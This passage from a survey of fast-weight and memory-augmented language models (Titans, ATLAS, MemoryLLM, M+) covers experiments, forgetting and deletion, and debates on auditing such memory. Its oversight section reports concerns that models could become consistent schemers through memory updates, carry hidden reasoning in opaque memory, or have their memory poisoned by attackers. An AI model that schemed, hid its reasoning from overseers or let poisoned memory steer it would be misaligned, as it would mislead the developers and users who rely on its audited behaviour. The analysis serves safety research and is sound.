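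2. It puts the persistent vectors and the retrieved vectors in front of the segment and runs attention over the whole sequence.
3. It updates the memory on the output of attention.
4. It reads the updated memory and combines the result with the output of attention.

Attention runs before the write, so it can filter what reaches the memory. It also blends the segment's tokens with the persistent vectors and the memory's older contents, so even a perfect record of one write would not point to a single word.

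In the memory-as-gate design, the input goes to the memory and to sliding-window attention in parallel, and the model multiplies their outputs element by element. In the memory-as-layer design, the input goes through the memory first, and attention then processes the memory's output. Behrouz and colleagues also tested the memory without attention.

### Google's experiments

The models had 170, 340, 400 and 760 million parameters. The largest trained on 30 billion tokens and the others on 15 billion, in sequences of about 4,000 tokens. The results below are for ordinary text at 760 million parameters. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

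| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Average accuracy on eight language and common-sense tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 25.21 | 48.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 21.18 | 49.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet with attention | 19.88 | 51.4 |
| Titans memory without attention | 20.04 | 51.5 |
| Titans, memory as context | 19.93 | 52.5 |
| Titans, memory as gate | 18.61 | 52.5 |
| Titans, memory as layer | 19.07 | 50.9 |

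Behrouz and colleagues conclude that all three arrangements outperform the earlier hybrids of memory and attention, but in this table only the gate version beats Gated DeltaNet with attention on both measures. The context version has slightly higher perplexity, and the layer version scores lower on the eight tests.

The large margin over the Transformer may be partly due to a weak baseline. At 340 million parameters, the Transformer in the Titans comparison predicted Wikipedia text much worse than Gated DeltaNet (a perplexity of 31.5 against 27.0). When Loo and colleagues trained both models at the same size on a similar amount of text from a different dataset, the Transformer did better (25.3 against 26.6).

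The advantage is clearer on long texts. Behrouz and colleagues hid one needle in texts of up to 16,000 tokens, four times the training length, in three versions of the task. At 16,000 tokens, the memory without attention found 96%, 80% and 81% of the needles, and the context version found 98%, 97% and 95%. A TTT layer, which has neither momentum nor a forgetting gate, found 88%, 4% and 0%.

Removing one component at a time from the memory without attention gives an idea of what each contributes:

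| Version of the memory | Perplexity | Accuracy on long texts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 27.01 | 92.7 |
| Single matrix instead of a network | 28.49 | 85.3 |
| No momentum | 28.98 | 87.1 |
| No forgetting gate | 29.04 | 85.6 |
| No persistent vectors | 27.63 | 92.5 |

Forgetting contributes about as much on long texts as the switch from a matrix to a network. The persistent vectors contribute almost nothing there.

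Behrouz and colleagues tested the longest texts with BABILong, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts scattered through a very long document. They fine-tuned a small context version of Titans on the task and ran it on texts of more than 2 million tokens. It outperformed both GPT-4 and a search-assisted Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 70 times as many parameters. The large models were not fine-tuned on the benchmark, so the comparison favours Titans. The result shows that a small memory can carry facts across millions of tokens when it has been trained for the kind of fact the questions require, but it gives less reason to expect the same for arbitrary details.

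### Whether a deeper memory helps

Behrouz and colleagues also varied the number of layers in the memory from one to four. Memories with more layers predicted better at every text length, and in smaller models they also held up better as the text grew. However, training slowed steadily with each added layer.

In *Modular TTT*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result. They built TTT memories from interchangeable parts and trained models of 160 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. A single matrix reached a loss of 3.038, and a matrix followed by a simple nonlinear function reached 3.021. Every memory with two matrices in sequence did worse, at 3.11 or above, and some failed to train. However, adding a decay gate lowered the single matrix's loss from 3.201 to 3.038, which agrees with the Titans result on forgetting.

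Their explanation starts with the fact that the same memory can exist in many forms. In a two-matrix linear memory, doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves every answer unchanged. But the gradient for each matrix depends on the size of the other, so the next write has a different effect. Training therefore has to find both the right contents and a division of scale between the matrices that suits later writes. This also complicates inspection, because two memory states that give identical answers to every query can give different answers after the same sentence is written to both.

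Loo and colleagues' results support Titans on prediction, because their two-layer memory outperformed Gated DeltaNet. Differences in how gradients were computed within chunks may explain part of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues computed all the gradients in a chunk of 256 tokens from the same starting weights, while Loo and colleagues refined theirs towards the exact token-by-token values. Even so, the two-layer memory did not retrieve more than Gated DeltaNet from the longest texts. With 1.3 billion parameters and two rounds of refinement, it found 17.5% of the needles at 16,000 tokens and 14.7% at 32,000, while Gated DeltaNet found 18.8% and 17.5%.

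### A small reimplementation

Google had not released code for Titans when Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt it from the published description in *Titans Revisited*. They had to decide several things the description leaves open, such as whether the model predicts from all chunks or only the last one, and whether a context block can be stacked like an ordinary layer. They also objected that the original experiments do not isolate the effect of updating the memory during use.

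The memory helped in their tests, but the gains varied widely. When the model had to fill in masked words in news articles, the context version got 5.5% right, compared with 5.4% for attention alone and 5.6% for a standard Transformer that did not divide the text into chunks. Film recommendations were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right film always ranks first and 0.5 when it always ranks second. The score rose from 0.34 with attention alone to 0.44 with the memory, compared with 0.45 for a standard recommendation model. Di Nepi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to chunking, which hides most of the sequence from attention, so the memory has to compensate.

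On a standard dataset of electricity-transformer temperatures, the memory without attention had a squared error of 0.487, just below the 0.493 of a competing model, iTransformer. Behrouz and colleagues had reported 0.420 against 0.454 on the same data, so the memory's error was higher than they reported and its lead was smaller.

Di Nepi and colleagues then froze everything except the memory and kept updating it on news text with its own key-value loss. Over 50 passes, accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place, then slowly declined. They suggest that the memory moved away from what the frozen key and value matrices could use.

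In normal use, Titans also keeps the slow weights frozen, but the memory reads a text once and is used on that same text. The outer loop prepared it for that job, not for the 50 passes over a corpus in this test. The failure therefore doesn't contradict the needle results, but it counts against the idea that a Titans memory left running would steadily make the model better at its task.

The study is also small. Hardware limits kept its sequences to 128 to 512 tokens and its chunks mostly to 32 to 128, far below the lengths Google designed the memory for. The masked-word scores are so low that differences of a tenth of a point mean little, and Di Nepi and colleagues acknowledge that Titans is sensitive to settings they may not have tuned well. As in the original comparisons, removing the memory also removes its trained starting weights, so the gain from including it is not all due to writing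 during use.

### Updating over a window of tokens

A Titans memory takes each new gradient from one token. Behrouz, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, replaced this with a loss over the last c tokens:

Σ_{i=t−c+1}^{t} γ_i ‖M(φ(k_i)) − v_i‖²

The model computes the weights γ_i, which lie between 0 and 1, and can drop a token from the sum by setting its weight to zero. Momentum in Titans also brings in earlier tokens, but it reuses their old gradients, while ATLAS checks those tokens again against a more recent state of the memory. In the earlier two-item example, the delta rule stored the second item correctly but left 4.92 at the first key instead of 3. If the window still covers the first item, its error of 1.92 enters the next gradient, and the next write reduces it.

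The function φ expands each key with products of its own numbers. If φ stops at products of two, a key (a, b) becomes (1, a, b, a², ab, b²). A key of 128 numbers would grow to 8,385 numbers, which leaves far more room for keys that do not overlap, without adding parameters to the matrix that produces the keys. ATLAS also replaces plain gradient descent with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of an update across its directions so that a few don't dominate.

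Removing parts of ATLAS one at a time showed that the window and the expanded keys mattered most. Shrinking the window to one token raised perplexity from 19.97 to 21.98, and removing the expansion raised it to 22.14. Removing Muon lowered perplexity slightly, to 19.65, but also lowered accuracy on the common-sense tests by 0.2 points. At 1.3 billion parameters, ATLAS reached a perplexity of 14.97, against 15.60 for Titans. On BABILong, the two were level up to 1 million tokens, but at 10 million the accuracy of Titans dropped while ATLAS stayed above 80%.

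On six tests of looking up information in a given text, the Transformer averaged 53.6, ATLAS 43.7, Titans 42.3 and Gated DeltaNet 40.3. ATLAS therefore closed only about an eighth of the gap between Titans and the Transformer, although Behrouz, Li and colleagues write that their changes can close the gap with Transformers.

Li, Behrouz and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ATLAS, say that memories of this kind do not yet match the best Transformers. They attribute this partly to slow training, because the small chunks these memories need often leave more than 90% of a chip's computing capacity idle. Their remedy, TNT, uses one global memory that writes in chunks of 2,048 tokens or more, and local memories that write in small chunks and reset to their trained starting state at regular intervals. The resets let chips work on different stretches of the text at once. TNT trained up to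 17 times as fast as the most accurate Titans setup, and its models also predicted better.

In Titans, the inner loop trains the memory to respond to keys, but the model reads it with queries, which may be quite different. The memory may therefore hold the right value for a key and still return something else when queried. TNT also corrects this mismatch, by projecting each query for the local memories onto the directions of recent keys before reading.

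### Surprise as a guide to what to keep

None of these results tests whether surprising tokens are the ones that a model will need later. Swamynathan (2026), in *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval*, measured something close to this in a small TTT model with 15.8 million parameters. The model had an extra cache that stored exact copies of the tokens on which the memory's error was among the highest in the recent text. When a needle came a tenth of the way through a text, the cache held at most 1% of the needle's tokens when the question came. For needles halfway through texts of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, it held 49% to 66%. At the start of a text, the memory has learned nothing yet, so its error is high on every token and the needle does not stand out.

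Swamynathan suggests that Titans may have the same bias but did not test this. The mechanism would have to be somewhat different, because a token in Titans doesn't need to pass a threshold. Early tokens produce large writes, but so do all their neighbours, and the forgetting gate has the longest time to erase these early writes. Swamynathan's model also had a problem besides storage, since even when he forced the needle into the cache, the model never reproduced it in full in 450 trials.

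Surprise can also be the wrong criterion for the task. *On Memory* (2025) added Titans memories to world models, which predict the next image of a scene. The modified models did worse than the baseline on most measures of image quality, although the error in their internal representation was lower. One explanation in the paper is that the next image depends mainly on the latest ones, while a surprise-based memory favours the most unusual ones.

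## MemoryLLM and M+: pools of hidden vectors that rewrite themselves

The memories so far are all weights that the input changes. In *MEMORYLLM*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) instead stored hidden vectors, the same kind that attention already reads. They wanted a model that could absorb new facts after release without retraining, so they gave each of the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B a pool of N = 7,680 vectors. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the pools hold about a billion numbers in total.

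### Writing a passage into the pool

Each token reads the memory by attending to all the vectors in its layer's pool as well as to the earlier tokens of the text. The pool has a fixed size, so reading it takes the same amount of computation however much the model has stored.

To write a passage of 512 tokens, each layer produces K = 256 new vectors:

1. It puts the last K vectors of its pool in front of the passage's hidden vectors.
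2. It processes them together, so that the passage can attend to those K vectors.
3. It sends its output to the next layer and also keeps the last K output vectors as new memory.
4. It drops K old vectors at random, closes the gaps and adds the new ones at the end.

For example, suppose a pool holds six vectors (a, b, c, d, e, f) and K = 2. The layer processes e and f together with the passage and produces g and h. If the random draw removes b and e, the pool becomes (a, c, d, f, g, h), though g and h may contain some of the information from e.

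The new vectors come from the positions of the passage's last 256 tokens. They can contain information about the first 256 tokens only through attention, so a memory vector does not correspond to a single word the way a cache entry roughly does.

Updating the pool takes only a forward pass, with no gradient step, and the Transformer's weights stay fixed, as Wang and colleagues explain in their replies to conference reviewers. The pool is a memory state, and the Transformer itself is the update rule. Wang and colleagues still call the pool "self-updatable parameters", which makes some sense because it is large, comes with the model and can affect every later answer.

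The outer loop trains the Transformer to write useful vectors. In the basic exercise, the model writes the first part of a document to the pool and then predicts the next part. Other exercises spread a document over many writes or put unrelated documents in between, so the model has to use older vectors. The vectors from each passage stay in the pool after the training step, so a newly released MemoryLLM starts with a pool full of vectors from training documents.

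### How fast old text disappears

Each update drops K of the N vectors at random, so any one vector survives with probability 1 − K/N. The draws are independent from one update to the next, so the expected share of a passage's vectors left after t further updates is

(1 − K/N)^t

With N = 7,680 and K = 256, K/N is 1/30.

| Further updates | Tokens read since | Expected share left | Vectors left per layer, out of 256 |
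|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 97% | 247 |
| 10 | 5,120 | 71% | 182 |
| 30 | 15,360 | 36% | 93 |
| 100 | 51,200 | 3% | 9 |

After N/K updates, the share is always close to 1/e, or 37%. A larger pool or a smaller K therefore slows forgetting, but a smaller K also stores each passage in fewer vectors. Wang and colleagues tested this with questions from NaturalQA and SQuAD. Right after storing the relevant passage, the model correctly answered 46% of the NaturalQA questions and 39% of the SQuAD questions with K = 256, but only 34% and 25% with K = 128.

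The formula gives the share of a passage's vectors that remain, but correct answers disappear faster than the vectors do. After 20 updates, the passage still improved accuracy, but by less than the formula predicts. Wang and colleagues suggest that losing some of a passage's vectors can be enough to stop the model from giving the exact answer. They call the formula an upper bound, although SQuAD accuracy was above it at the second step, which is possible because several vectors can hold the same information.

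### False facts and repeated updates

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the pool can override what the model learned in training. They used 2,000 false statements from the CounterFactual benchmark and compared the pool with methods that edit the weights or put the statement in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent. For the first two kinds of question, the false answer counts as correct.

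| Method | The new statement | The statement reworded | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryLLM before the write | 15.7 | 17.6 | 82.1 |
| MemoryLLM after the write | 98.5 | 82.2 | 57.0 |
| Statement in the prompt (IKE) | 99.8 | 96.2 | 45.4 |
| Targeted weight edit (ROME) | 82.6 | 75.2 | 55.8 |
| Constrained fine-tuning (FT-L) | 47.2 | 18.0 | 83.3 |

MemoryLLM had the best overall score, but writing the false statement into its pool also lowered its accuracy on unrelated facts by 25 points. Putting the statement in the prompt lowered this accuracy even more, so the model may be treating its pool much like recent text. On zsRE, a benchmark of 10,000 factual statements, writing to the pool caused no such drop.

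MemoryLLM tested endurance by updating the pool 650,000 times over three days and repeatedly asking about the latest passage, and accuracy did not decline. Nothing from the starting pool could have survived that long, so the ability to write to the pool and read from it must lie in the fixed weights.

The test is narrow, however, because the passages came from the same two datasets, reshuffled and repeated, and the questions covered only the newest passage. A reviewer asked how to guard against updates that make the model's answers worse or less safe. Wang and colleagues replied that constant updating during training keeps the vectors statistically similar, and that the Transformer's weights don't change. These points help explain why the model keeps working, but neither limits how a stored passage can affect its answers.

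### M+: keeping what the pool drops

MemoryLLM permanently loses the vectors it drops. *M+* (Wang, Krotov and colleagues, 2025) instead moves them to a long-term store in the computer's main memory, outside the GPU. It records each vector's age and discards the oldest ones when the store is full. M+ is based on Llama-3.1-8B and has a pool of 10,240 vectors per layer. Each update moves 256 of these, or one in 40, to the store.

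In each layer, a trained retriever made up of two small networks selects which stored vectors to bring back. One network turns the current hidden vectors into queries, and the other turns stored vectors into short keys. The layer fetches the 2,560 vectors whose keys best match the queries, sorts them by age, and attends to them along with the pool. The retriever was trained to rank vectors from earlier parts of the same document above vectors that were in the pool before that document.

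*mplus-8b*, YuWangX's model card for M+, lists the store's size as 153,600 vectors per layer. Over 32 layers, that comes to about 20 billion numbers, two and a half times the number of weights in the model.

Wang and colleagues report that M+ extends retention from under 20,000 tokens to over 160,000. Part of this gain comes from a newer base model and more training. A version with the same base model but no long-term store retained information for up to about 50,000 tokens on SQuAD and 30,000 on NaturalQA. This comparison does not isolate the store's effect, because the last stage of training also trained M+ to recall text from about 200 passages back, compared with about 60 in the earlier stages.

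At 160,000 tokens, though, most of what M+ recalls clearly comes from the store, because the formula predicts that less than one of a passage's 256 vectors remains in each layer's pool after about 300 updates. The retriever found about 30% of the relevant vectors, compared with 3% for a random choice. It also outperformed a version of M+ that stored keys and values and selected them by attention score. On shorter texts, the memory was a disadvantage. With inputs of 16,000 tokens, M+ averaged 32.8 on six question-answering tests, while plain Llama-3.1-8B averaged 35.8.

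*MemDefrag* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports less favourable results. At step 50 of a retention test on NaturalQA, MemoryLLM answered 17.4% of the questions, M+ 17.6%, and *MemDefrag*'s method 43.0%. If M+ retains text as well as its developers report, it should have been well ahead of MemoryLLM by that step. *MemDefrag* attributes much of the loss to compressing every 512 tokens into 256 vectors. A long-term store can't recover what is lost this way, because it receives only the compressed vectors.

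Neither design appears to be in wide use. In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2025), who all worked on M+, describe this kind of memory as largely confined to academic research and typically less capable than commercial systems.

### Compared with fast weights and the cache

One of MemoryLLM's reviewers related it to fast weights, and another compared its vectors to a key-value cache. MemoryLLM partly resembles both weights and working state on the four properties that usually separate them.

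| | Key-value cache | Fast weights | MemoryLLM's pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the numbers are written | Ordinary computation | An update rule, often a gradient step | Ordinary computation |
| How long they last | Until the request or conversation ends | Usually until the text ends | Until a random draw removes them |
| Who shares them | One user | Usually one user | Everyone who uses that copy, unless the operator keeps separate pools |
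| When anyone examines them | Only for inputs that testers try | Starting weights before release, later states only for texts that testers try | Starting pool before release, later states only for texts that testers try |

The last row doesn't show what happens to the trained starting state. Most fast-weight designs keep their trained starting weights as part of the memory or restore them at a reset. MemoryLLM instead loses vectors from its starting pool at the same rate as those added later, so after 100 updates about 97% of the starting pool that an auditor could have inspected is gone.

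With random dropping, each vector also stays unchanged until it is deleted. A fast-weight memory instead adds each new item to numbers that already hold others, so every write can alter all the earlier items. Wang and colleagues tried something similar, merging old vectors with new ones, but found that this often damaged both, so that the model could not fully recover even the latest passage. *G-MemLLM* (2026) returns to partial overwriting but controls it with a learned gate.

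How long a memory lasts doesn't depend on whether it is stored as vectors or as weights. Jeong (2026), in *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs*, attached six kinds of memory to the same frozen model and kept all of them between conversations. Five were banks of vectors and one was a fast-weight matrix. With the larger of two memory sizes, all six helped the model recall facts from earlier sessions, and the matrix did best. Three failed at the smaller size. Jeong calls this a pilot study, and it used a single model and dataset, but it shows that a developer can make either form persistent.

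### Tracing or deleting one item

If a user asks the operator of a MemoryLLM system to delete a passage, the operator must first find the passage's vectors. Random dropping makes this harder because the remaining vectors move towards the front of the pool by an unpredictable amount at every update. Another reviewer asked Wang and colleagues whether they could track which vectors hold which information. Software can at least record where each vector came from, and M+ used such records to train the retriever and to count how many relevant vectors were retrieved.

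However, a vector can also contain information from passages other than the one it came from. Each write also processes the last K vectors of the pool, so traces of one passage can end up in the vectors of the next, and from there in later ones. Removing every vector that came from the passage would leave these traces in place. Finding these traces would require some way of decoding stored vectors.

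*Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) measured a similar problem in AI agents. Deleting the stored record of an item had no effect on how often the item leaked, because copies remained in the agent's summary, plan and cache. Such copies would be harder to find in a MemoryLLM pool because they are not text.

Waiting for later updates to remove the passage is not reliable either. With MemoryLLM's settings, the expected number of the passage's vectors falls below one per layer only after about 164 updates, and a few could last much longer. M+ moves dropped vectors to its long-term store, where the retriever can bring them back. Wang and colleagues warn that such models could store sensitive information for longer than intended.

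Random dropping also makes a pool harder to reconstruct. Anyone with the weights and the transcript can rebuild a key-value cache, but to rebuild a pool they would also need its starting contents, the way the software divided the text into passages, and a record of every random draw. Two copies of the model that read the same text will end up with different memories unless they also make the same random draws.

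## Three views of what this memory is

People who agree on every equation behind a Titans memory or a MemoryLLM pool can still disagree about what it is. One view is that it is a second set of weights that nobody has examined. Another is that it is the working state of a model that developers examined before release. A third is that the label matters less than whether the operator can record, limit and undo each change. Few people have argued about Titans or MemoryLLM in these terms. Most of the arguments here come from debates about trained networks in general or about continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after release, and some need adapting to fit this kind of memory.

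### A second set of weights

Fast weights are literally weights. Gradient steps update them, each one helps store many items, and the model multiplies hidden vectors by them just as it does with its trained parameters. In-Place TTT even updates a matrix that already holds part of what the model learned in training. People who see the memory as unexamined weights conclude that it deserves even more suspicion than other trained networks, because its contents form after the model is audited.

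*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, expresses the worry about legibility most directly. It starts from the idea that people can follow a model's chain of thought because training first taught the model to imitate human writing, so the model has to use a word like "cook" roughly as people do. Nothing similar ties the numbers in a memory to human meanings. The outer loop makes the memory useful for the model's later predictions, and any encoding that achieves this is acceptable.

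Sheffield and colleagues consider future models with "opaque memory banks", which save internal activations and feed them back in later. They find it "scary" to train a model to "repeatedly fetch and store information in ways humans can't understand". MemoryLLM already does this on a small scale. They also worry about TTT-E2E because its outer loop "explicitly optimizes the AI to record opaque cognitions in its weights". By their account, both designs increase opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable step. They don't expect interpretability tools to replace readable reasoning soon.

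Other writers are more concerned with when the model changes. The abstract of *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, points out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models "assume a single static base model". One example is training on feedback, which adjusts one set of weights towards answers that raters prefer and can teach a model to refuse harmful requests. But the model must recognise a request as harmful to refuse it, and new memory contents could change how it interprets the request even though the slow weights do not change. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues proved that even unlimited black-box testing of a fixed model cannot certify its behaviour after a single gradient update.

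Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, expects lasting memory to arrive for economic reasons. People who cannot learn anything new are hard to employ in knowledge work, and an AI agent that learns on the job would have a large advantage over one that does not. But such an agent would also accumulate new beliefs and behaviours, which could change its alignment, meaning how well it keeps to the goals its developers intended. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* describes a more specific threat, in which a model that was aligned at the start of its deployment, or that schemed only occasionally, could become a consistent schemer through updates to its long-term memory. An audit that was accurate at release might therefore be a poor guide to the model months later.

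Both arguments are about memory that outlasts a session. They apply to text notes as well as to fast weights, so they concern timing rather than legibility.

Attackers could also write to the memory. *Remember*, an opinion column about Titans in Communications of the ACM, describes how people might feed bad information to a chatbot that learns in use. It compares this to poisoning the cache of the Domain Name System, in which an attacker plants a false address in the records that computers use to find a website, sending later visitors to the wrong place. The comparison fits best if many users share one memory, which the column assumes may happen. The column concludes that the new feature "may also need guarding".

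The strongest form of the case is that developers can neither read the contents of a memory that fills up after release nor test them in advance. Developers cannot read trained weights either, but they make up for it by testing those same weights in thousands of sessions.

### The working state of an examined model

The designers of these systems mostly take the opposite view for granted. Cho and colleagues describe their update as a fixed algorithm learned before deployment, and Wang and colleagues told their reviewers that MemoryLLM's Transformer never changes. A short derivation shows why this matters. Let U be the update rule, x_t the token at position t, and θ the slow weights, which include the memory's starting state M_0. Each write then has the form

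M_t = U_θ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

The same formula gives M_{t−1} from M_{t−2} and the token before, and so on back to the start. Substituting it repeatedly leaves

M_t = F_θ(x_1, x_2, …, x_t)

The right-hand side contains only the text and the parameters that developers examined. The memory state and the answers that depend on it add no information beyond these. The same is true of an ordinary Transformer, with the key-value cache in place of M_t. Testing either model on a text therefore also tests the state that the text produces.

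An ordinary model also enters previously unseen hidden states whenever it receives a new prompt. People usually say that developers tested the model on a sample of inputs and that it may behave differently on others, not that it has acquired new, unexamined weights. A defender of the working-state view would say the same about fast weights. The defender could also cite Schlag and colleagues' result that attention without the softmax is already a fast-weight memory, which makes calling M a state or a set of weights partly a choice of notation.

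Resets strengthen this case. If the software returns the memory to M_0 at the start of each text, a false statement in the memory can do harm for no longer than one in a prompt. Without resets, the formula still holds, but x_1 is the first token the memory ever read, possibly months earlier and from a different user. For MemoryLLM, the formula also requires a record of the random draws.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) instead separates methods that use extra computation to improve a single answer, for example by sampling several answers, from methods that write information back into the system, so that earlier inputs influence later behaviour. The first group usually leaves the system unchanged. The paper puts TTT layers in the second group and counts them as continual learning, even though they compress information within a single test sequence. Defenders of the working-state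 view can accept this classification and still object to the alarm, because an ordinary cache also lets the start of a text influence what the model does at the end.

### What full access to the numbers gives

An argument first made about neural networks in general also supports the working-state view. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay, the interpretability researcher Nora Belrose compared training an AI with raising a child. Nobody can record most of the neurons in a child's brain or measure the strength of its connections, so parents rely on examples, rewards and punishments. A neural network is a "white box" by comparison, because its developers have "full read-write access" to its internals. They can also use backpropagation to calculate how to change every weight to improve the network on any measure they choose. In a later essay, *AI is easy to control*, Belrose and Quintin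 Pope added that researchers can reset an AI's memories between experiments, which lets them repeat a test exactly and prevents the AI from adapting to the tester.

Developers have the same access to fast weights, which Belrose and Pope were not writing about. In the delta-rule example, they can read the two-number memory's state after two writes, (4.92, 2.56), and calculate that the query (0.6, 0.8) returns 5.

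- Reading the state gives both numbers exactly.
- Differentiating shows how the answer depends on each number. Raising the first by 1 raises this answer by 0.6, and raising the second by 1 raises it by 0.8.
- Ablating, which means setting part of the network to zero, shows what that part contributes. With the second number at zero, the answer falls from 5 to 2.95.
- Resetting to (0, 0) removes everything the memory picked up from the text.

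Neuroscientists cannot do any of this as precisely to a person's memory. The same calculations work for a memory with millions of numbers, and computers do them quickly. However, none of the four operations shows what the 5 refers to. Differentiation and ablation also need a query, so a tester who does not think to ask about a topic will not find what the memory holds on it.

Critics made this objection about trained weights soon after Belrose's essay appeared. One compared a model to a computer program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation, which anyone can open but hardly anyone can understand. Belrose replied that running gradient descent on a network takes almost no resources and is enough for good-enough alignment, and that interpretability is a bonus. The critic answered that a black box with many knobs on the outside is still a black box, because being able to shape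 a system differs from being able to see how it works.

This reply matters more for fast weights than for trained ones. Belrose's confidence rests on gradient descent serving a goal that people chose. If a network contained a secret plot, training on human feedback would tend to remove it, because the plot would not improve the feedback. In a memory that is already in use, gradient steps serve to bind keys to values or predict the next token, and nobody evaluates each write. A developer could also run a corrective gradient step on the memory, but would first need some measure of what the memory should not contain.

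Byrnes (2023) argues in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that once a system that keeps learning has read the morning newspaper, its weights are no longer the ones researchers experimented on, so their results are "invalid (or at least, open to question)". Byrnes was writing about future brain-like AI and exempted language models because their weights stay fixed, but that exemption doesn't cover models with fast weights, which change during use.

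Belrose answered that researchers can include the learning in their experiments by letting the system learn for a while in different environments and observing the results. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, thought that someone who had watched a person's mind for a year, including many mornings when the person read a newspaper, would have a good idea of how much one more newspaper could change it. Byrnes agreed that a newspaper would probably do no harm, but thought the better question was whether values can change over years. Applied to fast weights, the disagreement is largely about how much input a memory processes between resets.

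### An increment to a known version

People who focus on how operators should handle this memory think that neither label settles the question. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes test-time training as having "training's persistence with deployment's per-query granularity". It takes the spread of such methods as the clearest sign that the division between training and use is becoming a continuum of update speeds. If so, a rule that applies only to "weights" or only to "state" would draw an arbitrary line along that continuum.

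Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, explain what a change to a released model costs in practice. A release gradually accumulates a benchmark report, a red-team review, integration tests and perhaps an outside body's approval, all of which refer to one exact set of numbers. If the operator replaces those numbers, all of this evidence describes a model that is no longer running. Liu and colleagues therefore leave the released file as it is and store what the model learns as a separate change δ, small enough to fit inside the rounding gaps of compressed weights. The model that people use is

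W_served = W_released + δ

Fast weights have the same structure, since W_t = W₀ + ΔW_t. In both cases an operator can save the change, limit its size, and subtract it to get the released version back. Liu and colleagues describe such an update as "an auditable increment against a fixed baseline". They do not claim that tests of the released model remain valid for the updated one. The operator can compare the two versions, but each increment still needs some examination of its own.

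In *Thomson* (2026), which describes continual training for institutions that want control over their own models, such an examination has to establish both how good the updated model is and what changed from the starting version. *Thomson* therefore tests six broad areas, including safety, the preservation of general abilities, and the professional skills that the training was meant to improve.

*Position* (2026) argues that reinforcement-learning systems should keep learning after deployment, but it acknowledges the case for avoiding updates altogether. Developers can test a fixed system exhaustively, catalogue its failures and work out the limits of its performance before anyone depends on it. The paper argues that because conditions change, a fixed system either gets worse in unsafe ways or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. A system that learns might also adapt to new safety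 rules without its developers having to train a replacement. If this is right, freezing a model replaces one kind of risk with another, and operators need good procedures for change in any case.

Procedures like these suit updates that someone decides to make. A Titans memory may change thousands of times while the model processes one long text, too often for anyone to approve each write. The nearest equivalent would be to save the memory state at intervals, keep the transcript and set rules for when to reset the memory.

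### Which designs fit which view

TTT-E2E comes closest to a second set of weights because it has no stored keys and values to check. A MemoryLLM pool shared by many users also fits this description, even though it holds hidden vectors rather than weights, because it lasts indefinitely and soon loses most of the starting contents that were audited.

The working-state view suits DeltaNet and Mamba-2 layers that start afresh with each text. Sheffield and colleagues also treat DeltaNet and Mamba more leniently than TTT, as only a moderate step beyond an ordinary Transformer. Titans fits this view too, as long as the software resets its memory. If an operator let the same Titans memory run for months, the case for calling it unexamined weights would be stronger, even though its equations would be the same.

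Designs that keep what they learn separate from the released model are the easiest to treat as increments. They include in-cell learning, Cho and colleagues' separate memory networks, and Ouyang and colleagues' method, which restores the old weights after each answer.

### Five questions that divide them

Much of the disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. Legibility: can a person with full access find out what a memory state holds? If researchers could decode fast weights about as well as they can trace a cache entry to its token, much of the case for treating them as a second set of weights would be gone.
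2. Persistence: how long does a state last, and how many people share it? The comparison with a prompt works only if resets are frequent and users have separate memories.
3. Test coverage: do tests before release reach the kinds of states that the memory enters in use? Because the state follows from the text, this depends on whether testers try texts that are similar enough to real ones, and long enough.
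4. Hidden reasoning: can a model use the memory to work through a problem in many steps, none of which appears as text? A memory that carried plans forward would be harder to oversee than one that stored only facts from a document.
5. Manageability: can an operator record, limit, undo and re-examine updates as fast as the memory makes them? If not, calling them increments to a known version does little to make them safer.

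## Whether the contents of the memory can be read

A memory that adds up its writes does not record them separately. In the earlier two-item example, plain addition stored 3 at key (1, 0) and 5 at key (0.6, 0.8), which left the memory at (6, 4). A single write of about 7.21 at key (0.83, 0.55) leaves the same state. Every query then returns the same result in both cases, so neither inspecting the state nor querying it can show which writes were made.

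Knowing which keys the model can use reduces the ambiguity. If the model writes only at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the state (6, 4) must hold a total of 3 at the first key and 5 at the second, although each total could have built up over several writes. The slow weights of a language model also limit the possible keys and values. But a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and a key may have only 128 numbers, so many combinations can fit the same state.

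Anyone with the input log can recompute every key and value by running the slow weights on it again, and can then calculate how much each write contributed to an answer.

Ordinary Transformers don't have this ambiguity, because the hidden vector at the last token determines the whole prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves this and gives a method that recovers the exact prompt in linear time. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that a problem with a single correct answer can still be hard to compute. A recurrent network can also keep every input recoverable. *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) constructs one that gives each input its own slice of the state, but such a state has to grow with the text, which a fixed-size memory is meant to avoid.

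### Reading stored pairs out of a small model

In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) read a memory state without using the log. They trained a simplified one-layer Mamba on lists of key-value pairs followed by queries. The resulting state looked like random numbers. They multiplied it on one side by the slow weights that turn tokens into queries, and on the other by the slow weights that turn the layer's output into a score for each token. This gave a table, with a column for every possible key and a row for every possible value, that closely matched the pairs in the text.

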